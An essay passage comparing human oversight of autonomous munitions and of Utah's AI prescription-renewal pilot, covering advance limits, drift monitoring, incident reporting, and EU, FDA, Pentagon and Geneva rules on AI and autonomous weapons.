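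An army can't easily copy Utah's phases. An operator could approve a munition's first 250 attacks, but only where the radio link works, and the army may want the munition for places where the link fails. Wood argues that people can still control a weapon they can't recall if they limit in advance what type of target it may attack, where it may search and for how long.

These limits reduce the number of people and vehicles that the weapon could attack by mistake. Suppose a munition searches a valley for tanks and has a 1% chance of mistaking any given farm vehicle for one. During the day, 20 farm vehicles pass through each hour. If the munition searches for two hours and finds no tank, it encounters 40 farm vehicles and has about a one-in-three chance of attacking one. If the commander instead limits the search to one hour at night, when only one farm vehicle passes through, the chance falls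 to 1% with the same software.

Limiting a weapon to a narrow target type, such as radar transmitters, excludes most civilian objects. Limiting it to a small area lets the commander study who lives there. If it operates only for a short time, the commander's information is still fairly fresh when it attacks. Landmines without a time limit still kill farmers decades after the wars in which they were laid.

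There is a strong argument that control does not require a person to watch the weapon. An operator who follows a poor video feed over a crowded town may have less influence on who dies than an officer who sends an unsupervised munition into an empty desert. The officer also decides without time pressure and may be able to ask for better information first.

### Changing conditions and bad faith

Limits set in advance work only if the commander's picture of the area stays accurate. In the valley example, shelling in the next town might send 50 vehicles full of families along the road at night. The chance that the munition attacks one of them would rise from 1% to about 40%, and if the radio link had failed, nobody could call the munition back. A shorter search makes such an attack less likely but can't prevent it.

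The enemy can also interfere with the limits. A munition that uses satellite signals to stay within its area may leave it if the enemy jams or falsifies those signals. A limited battery is more reliable because nobody can extend its life by radio. Designers could also have the munition disarm itself when it loses track of its position, but an army may be reluctant to accept this because the enemy could then defeat the munition by jamming.

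Limits on target type, place and time don't help if a tank crew surrenders after launch, because the tank still falls within all three. Where surrender is likely, limits set in advance are a poor substitute for someone who can see the crew and stop the attack.

Wood's approach is less reassuring when the user doesn't care about civilians. A commander who wants to terrorise a town can set the area to the town, the target type to any vehicle and the duration to a whole day. The munition would do exactly what the commander intended. This commander could also use artillery, so autonomy isn't the whole problem. But artillery needs crews, who can refuse or report what they have seen, whereas a few people could launch hundreds of autonomous munitions.

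Limits protect civilians from such a commander only if someone else sets them. Manufacturers could build in a maximum search time, and an army could require a second officer to approve any change to the target profile. Each munition could send a record of its settings to headquarters before launch, which would at least help investigators. But these measures won't stop a government that wants the attacks, because it controls the officers and the records. Doctronic, by contrast, answers to a state office that can end its pilot.

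### Monitoring for drift

Testing and limits are based on what people knew before they released a system. Conditions then change, and the system's performance may gradually get worse, which engineers call drift. Michigan's sepsis model, for example, produced far more alerts when COVID-19 arrived. An institution that no longer reviews each decision needs another way to notice such changes.

The quickest method is to watch what goes into the system and what comes out. In Utah's first results, Doctronic's software escalated 28% of cases. With 260 requests a month, that would be about 73 escalations, and the number would usually vary between 58 and 87 by chance alone. If it fell to 50, someone should find out why. The patients may have been unusually healthy that month, or a software update may have made the program less likely to escalate a case. This check takes little work because nobody has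 to decide which prescriptions were right.

Tracking the share of cases that the software escalates also misses many problems. If regulators discovered a new danger in a common drug, the software could keep escalating 28% of cases while renewing that drug for patients who should no longer take it. Institutions therefore need to check a sample of decisions and find out what happened to the patients. They should also compare groups, since an overall error rate of 1% could combine a rate of 0.5% for 90% of patients with 5.5% for the other 10%.

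Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, warns that companies may significantly change a tool after a health system has accepted it, with less scrutiny than the tool got at first, TechTarget reports. If Doctronic replaced its language model after 1,250 reviews, those reviews would be evidence about the old version. The state could require the company to rerun a fixed set of difficult cases after every update and to return to full review if the answers change much.

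### Reporting incidents and stopping the system

Checking samples of decisions can take months to reveal a rare danger that a thorough investigation of a single injury might expose at once. Doctronic must tell the state about complaints and any harm it learns a prescription renewal has caused. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has stricter rules for newer pilots that diagnose and treat patients. Companies must report a severe adverse event, critical failure or data breach within 24 hours. The software must then stop working autonomously, and doctors go back to reviewing every case.

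A company can report only the harm it hears about. A patient who starts bleeding will probably go to the nearest hospital, where nobody may know that software renewed the blood thinner. The patient can complain, but Utah directs general concerns to the AI office, complaints about a clinician's conduct to the licensing division and those about deceptive business practices to a third body. An injured patient may not know which applies. The absence of reported incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The state could learn more by matching the list of renewals against hospital admissions, while protecting patients' privacy.

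Someone must also have the authority to stop the system and be willing to do so. It helps to set the conditions for stopping it in advance, as the 24-hour rule does, because a company will be tempted to explain away an accident, and a regulator that has promoted a pilot program may be too.

Stopping a system also requires a replacement. Suppose software handles 10,000 prescription renewals a month and the state orders a return to full review. At three minutes each, doctors would need 500 hours a month to check them. If the clinics had already let those doctors go, patients would run out of medicine. An institution that wants to be able to withdraw a system has to keep some of the staff the system was supposed to replace, or arrange in advance to borrow others.

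### Why war provides less feedback

Each of these methods is harder to use for weapons. After a renewal, the patient is usually alive, easy to identify and able to complain. But when a munition attacks after losing its radio link, the site may be in enemy territory and the witnesses may be dead. The other side may report civilian deaths, but the army may dismiss the reports as propaganda, sometimes correctly.

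Without reliable results, an army can't calculate an error rate. Suppose investigators confirm what 50 munitions hit in a month, and every target was lawful. By the same calculation as for the 250 renewals, up to 6% of attacks could still be hitting the wrong targets. The confirmed attacks are also unlikely to be a random sample, because investigators can reach some places more easily than others. By the time they collect more cases, the enemy may have changed its camouflage and decoys, so the older results may no longer apply.

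Secrecy makes the problem worse. For example, while the Pentagon kept its investigation of the Minab school strike secret, outsiders couldn't judge whether it had corrected the strike's causes.

An army at war also has stronger reasons than a hospital to keep using a faulty system. Michigan's hospital could pause its sepsis alerts and rely on its nurses, but a unit that gave up its air defence might not survive the next attack. Even good feedback helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody acted on the known faults in the Patriot's friend-or-foe system.

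Armies can improve some of this. Munitions could transmit their last images while they still have a link, and a team outside the unit could examine a sample of strikes. Before a campaign, commanders could agree on conditions for suspending a weapon, such as a single attack on friendly forces. Exercises can also provide reliable results if a team that knows the weapon well tries to fool it. Until an army has such evidence, it has less justification than a hospital for giving an unsupervised system more freedom, whether through wider areas, more target types or longer search times.

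## What laws and governments now require

The law mostly demands less oversight of AI in war than in medicine, even though armies have less evidence than hospitals that their unsupervised systems work. The most detailed legal duty to have people oversee AI covers medical systems and exempts military ones, and governments largely write and apply the rules for their own autonomous weapons.

### Europe's duty to design for oversight

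Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, and software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse an output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. A hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority.

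Article 14 requires the middle of the three strengths of oversight, in which a person must be able to intervene but doesn't have to approve each output. It lets the form of oversight vary with the system's risks, autonomy and setting. An insulin pump with alarms and a suspend button could probably comply, even though it makes many decisions while its user is asleep. The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is sensible but may not help much, since trained doctors who knew about the bias still accepted wrong advice.

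Independent bodies that certify medical devices would check compliance before sale. National authorities could then take a product off the market or fine its maker up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a large company, the higher of these two limits would apply.

The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 August 2028. For emergency triage and other uses that the Act lists by name, the new date is 2 December 2027. The European Commission has also proposed that most of these duties should not apply directly to medical devices. Until the duties start, makers must still follow the EU's ordinary device law, which requires clinical evidence but has no equivalent of Article 14.

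### Software the FDA leaves to doctors

In 2016, the US Congress decided that some software for doctors is not a medical device, which puts it outside the FDA's control. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support explains how the agency applies this exemption. To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to a health professional and must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

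A program that suggests an antibiotic and shows the guideline and kidney test it used could qualify. Software that looks for bleeding on a head scan could not, because it analyses an image. A program that sends a prescription renewal straight to the pharmacy could not qualify either, because no professional considers the recommendation first.

Under the exemption, the FDA therefore relies on a doctor to check each output instead of checking the product itself. This would work well if doctors reliably caught the errors, but radiologists who could read GPT-4's reasoning still followed its wrong diagnoses in about 30% of readings.

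The 2026 guidance also relaxed the 2022 version's expectation that exempt software offer several options. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. This change may matter less than it seems, because in the same experiment, wrong advice did the most damage when it came at the top of a ranked list.

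For software that does count as a medical device, the FDA usually requires only institutional oversight. It can require evidence before sale, limit the approved uses and seek a recall, but it doesn't require a doctor to be involved in each decision. It authorised the eye test IDx-DR on that basis.

### Whether federal law lets software prescribe

Utah waived its own rules so that Doctronic's software could renew prescriptions, but a state can't waive federal law, as Sara Gerke, I. Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh argue in a 2026 article in the New England Journal of Medicine. Gerke told the University of Illinois that agreements under state law don't automatically make unproven medical technology legal under federal law. The three object more to Utah's approach than to autonomous renewal itself, which they accept may help patients in narrowly defined situations, according to the University of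 Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*.

Part of the dispute is about who can write a prescription. Under federal law, a prescription drug is "misbranded" if a pharmacy dispenses it without a prescription from a licensed practitioner, and selling a misbranded drug is a crime. Public Citizen, a consumer group, reports that it is unclear whether a "practitioner" must be human, and that Congress or the courts may have to decide.

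Utah could argue that the supervising doctor is the prescriber, because every renewal goes out under that doctor's licence. If a court agreed, the software wouldn't need to be a practitioner. American doctors already sign standing orders that let nurses vaccinate people the doctor has never met. But a court might want to see that the doctor had exercised some judgement, for example by writing the rules for each drug, and the case would be much weaker if the doctor had only lent a licence number.

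The other part is about whether the software is a medical device. Gerke, Cohen and Parikh think it probably is. Aaron and Robertson (2026), in *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, quote a description of the system as carrying out a "comprehensive medical assessment" that mirrors a licensed physician's decision-making. The FDA classifies products largely by their intended use, so this description makes it hard to argue that the software only handles paperwork. The FDA could settle the matter by acting but has signalled that it doesn't plan to. The pilot therefore depends on the FDA continuing not to act, which a new commissioner could change.

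A bill in Congress, the Health Technology Act, would let AI qualify as a practitioner. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* explains that the AI would still need authorisation from the state to prescribe the drug and clearance or approval from the FDA. The bill would thus require oversight by two regulators, but it would not require a doctor for each prescription. It is stricter than Utah's pilot in one respect, since the FDA has not assessed Doctronic's software.

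### States that disagree

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reports that Utah, in its agreement with Doctronic, also promised not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company. Utah also allows companies to have software renew psychiatric medicines. Other states have required more human oversight. A 2025 Texas law lets health practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis but requires them to review the records it creates. Illinois passed a law the same year that bars companies from offering automated therapy, prohibits AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care, and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI produces.

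California's rule is narrower. Since 2025, a health insurer there may not let AI alone refuse to pay for care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision, although software may approve a claim by itself. This fits the earlier argument that patients have a stronger claim to a human decision when care is refused than when it is approved. It also costs less than having people review every claim. If an insurer refuses 10% of claims, the rule requires a person for one case in ten.

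The Illinois and California laws require the strongest kind of oversight for the decisions they cover, but a professional who spends a few seconds on each case may still technically comply. A state regulator would have trouble proving from the file that nobody had really considered the patient.

### Reviewing a new weapon

The ordinary laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that specific prohibitions and limits on these weapons are missing. The closest thing to a general oversight duty is the weapons review in Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

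The duty applies when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, and the review must determine whether using it would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers ask, for instance, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a specific military target and limit its effects. For an autonomous munition, the answer depends on how often, and in what terrain, its software mistakes a tractor for a tank, so the lawyers need good test data.

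Article 36 requires only institutional oversight. It doesn't require a person to watch the weapon or approve its attacks. States don't have to publish their reviews, and no outside body checks them. The US and Israel haven't joined the Protocol, although Pentagon policy requires similar reviews.

Governments can also decide how thorough a review is. In September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered reviewers to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The order is defensible for weapons that mostly destroy other machines, since troops may die while they wait for protection. But ten days would be very little time to examine a weapon that searches farmland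 for vehicles to attack.

### What the Pentagon's directive demands

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is more detailed. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's full text, attaches several specific requirements to its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request further input from an operator. The weapon's design and planned use must account for the risk to people and objects that aren't targets. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

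None of this requires a person to approve each target. A commander can exercise judgement by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, then let the munition find the individual tanks. The directive sets up an approval process for weapons that choose their own targets, so it does not prohibit them.

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Before fielding, the officials must also confirm that someone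 will monitor for such changes. On paper, these requirements address distribution shift better than many hospitals do.

The Pentagon's directive exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior review. One exemption covers autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones under an operator's supervision, as long as they attack objects rather than people. In effect, the Pentagon accepts a person who can intervene in place of some of the high-level approval. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, so the boundary between them and autonomous weapons matters. It depends partly on the term "specific target group", which the directive's glossary applies to a particular formation of tanks but not to a particular model of tank. A swarm sent after one formation could therefore avoid the senior review, while a swarm told to attack any tank of that model could not. If the formation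 scatters, the two swarms may behave in almost the same way.

The directive asks the military to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, rather than to the lowest possible level, and lets the department decide what is acceptable. Outsiders can't easily judge those decisions because the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress has enacted a provision on notification when the department waives the directive's requirements, which AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

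### American rules under revision

These rules may soon change. President Donald Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS. Regular reviews are a good idea for a fast-moving technology, though they also make it easier to loosen the rules gradually. The 90 days ran out in early September, but the public text is apparently still the January 2023 version.

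Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that a January 2026 memo on AI apparently removed the requirement for human judgement. This seems doubtful, because in July Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) still described the requirement as existing policy. But the memo did put speed first, and Human Rights Watch has reason to worry about how seriously officials will take a phrase they can interpret themselves.

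*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would write human oversight of autonomous weapons into law and define what it means. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene in or end its attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would have to record how it selected its targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

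The Senate draft would raise the American standard from institutional oversight to a requirement that a person be able to intervene. It isn't clear how a munition that has lost its radio link could comply. If the fail-safe must let an operator take manual control at any moment, the bill would rule out many of the weapons that armies want for places where the enemy jams their signals. If the munition only has to break off its attack when the link fails, armies could still use it, but the enemy could defeat it by jamming. The draft would also rely on the Pentagon's testing office, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

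The House version gives the Pentagon more freedom to write its own rules. The House passed it by 216 votes to 212 in July, but by mid-November the full Senate hadn't taken up its version and committee staff were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If they don't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Democratic majorities start again.

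### A supplier's attempt to set limits

A company can also try to impose oversight through its contract. The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis and planning. In contract negotiations, Anthropic asked to exclude two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, quote its argument that today's best models are not "reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger both soldiers and civilians.

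This argument is based on harm, so it could stop applying once models become reliable. Anthropic's objection to surveillance, that it violates fundamental rights, would still apply.

The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. No American law requires a person to approve an autonomous weapon's attacks, so those terms wouldn't require it either. There is still a reasonable case for them. Unlike companies, elected governments answer to voters and courts for how they fight, and commanders can't base plans on software that its maker might restrict during a war. The government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

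On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he would have the company designated a supply-chain risk. Human Rights Watch reports that the Pentagon quickly signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted the "any lawful use" condition.

Courts have split over the designations. In August, a federal court in California blocked one as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold another, made under a different law, and accepted the security argument. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, after Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. These rulings concern speech and government purchasing, so they don't decide how much human control a weapon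 needs.

The June memorandum weakened suppliers' position further. It bars an AI company from withdrawing a model from military use on its own, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Continuity matters to an army, but the rule also removes one of the few parties outside the chain of command that might stop a faulty system. Suppliers were never a dependable safeguard, since each can refuse only its own product, and by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other technology companies for its classified systems.

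### What Geneva agreed

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. More than 100 states want binding rules. In October 2026, a UN resolution calling for negotiations passed by 163 to five, with nine abstentions. The US, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons*.

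The convention works by consensus, however, so opponents can block an agreement that most states want. Campaigners had asked its review conference in Geneva to start treaty negotiations with a one-year deadline, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains. On 21 November, the conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

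The US and Russia opposed binding rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. News.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht* cites a group that also lists India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations. In earlier rounds, opponents argued that the existing laws of war are enough and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. Both points have some force, but neither is a reason for a state to object to writing down what existing law requires of these weapons.

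The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts had already agreed in September on a text that defines these weapons, after years of failing to do so. But the progress is modest, and the Geneva agreement does not currently require any army to change anything.

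How much any instrument requires will depend on its wording. Many states favour "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In a 2025 statement, 42 states called for "meaningful human control". NATO's principles ask for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. British policy aims for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement".

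A government could accept any of these phrases and still choose any of the three strengths of oversight. Unless the instrument specifies the kind of control required in each context, each army will decide for itself, much as the Pentagon does now.

### The Red Cross's prohibitions and limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict and those that target people directly, and restricting all others. Under the limits it has recommended since 2021, a permitted weapon could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radar transmitters. Users would have to limit how long it operated, how large an area it covered and how many attacks it made. They could use it only where no civilians or civilian objects were present, and a person would have to be able to supervise it and switch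 it off in time.

For weapons that attack objects, this requires limits set in advance and a person who can intervene. A system on a warship that intercepts missiles in the open sea would probably meet both requirements. The munition that searches a valley for tanks would fail by day, when farm vehicles pass through, and probably at night too, because an occasional tractor is still a civilian object. Any munition that loses its radio link would fail the supervision requirement. The Red Cross would therefore reject Wood's view that limits on target, place and time can be enough alone.

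For attacks on people, the proposal comes close to the strongest conclusion, because if no weapon may choose a human target by itself, a person has to choose each one. This treats a soldier on foot differently from a tank crew, even though destroying the tank would kill the crew too. The distinction makes more sense as a way to prevent mistakes than as an objection to machines deciding to kill, because a soldier on foot is much easier to mistake for a civilian than a tank is for a civilian vehicle.

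The proposal's main weakness is political. It would prohibit weapons that several armies are already building, and those armies' governments have to consent.

### What the US and China said, and what they wrote

Trump and President Xi Jinping of China discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

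Even if both leaders meant it, "involved" is a weak word, since it would cover a general who orders a thousand munitions into the air. The White House's written account of a 2024 meeting between Xi and President Joe Biden was narrower but clearer, because it affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Other governments can hold both countries to that text much more easily than to a remark by one side's treasury secretary.

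### Who can refuse

A medical regulator can refuse a product that someone else wants to sell. The company behind IDx-DR had to satisfy the FDA before clinics could use its software, and Utah can end Doctronic's pilot even if the company is satisfied with the results. Regulators sometimes decline to act, as the FDA has with Doctronic, and a state that wants to attract AI companies has a reason to be lenient. But patients can still sue, and the medical board could object publicly because the state had published the pilot's terms.

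A state that judges its own weapons has no outside regulator. The American officials who approve an autonomous weapon work for the department that wants to use it, and the deputy secretary can waive their review. They may still be careful because they don't want a weapon to attack friendly troops, but that motive is weaker when the people at risk are foreign civilians. In a democracy, the closest equivalent to a medical regulator is the legislature, which can withhold money and demand reports but depends on the military to tell it what happened.

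A binding treaty would help, though enforcing it would be hard. States that want one could negotiate it outside the convention, as others did with landmines and cluster munitions, but the US, Russia and Israel never joined either of those treaties. Inspectors can count missiles or look for chemical stockpiles, but they can't tell from the outside of a drone whether its software requires an operator's approval. Even if it did, an army could remove that requirement with an update after they left. Inspectors would need the drone's records of how it chose its targets, which few governments would show to a rival.
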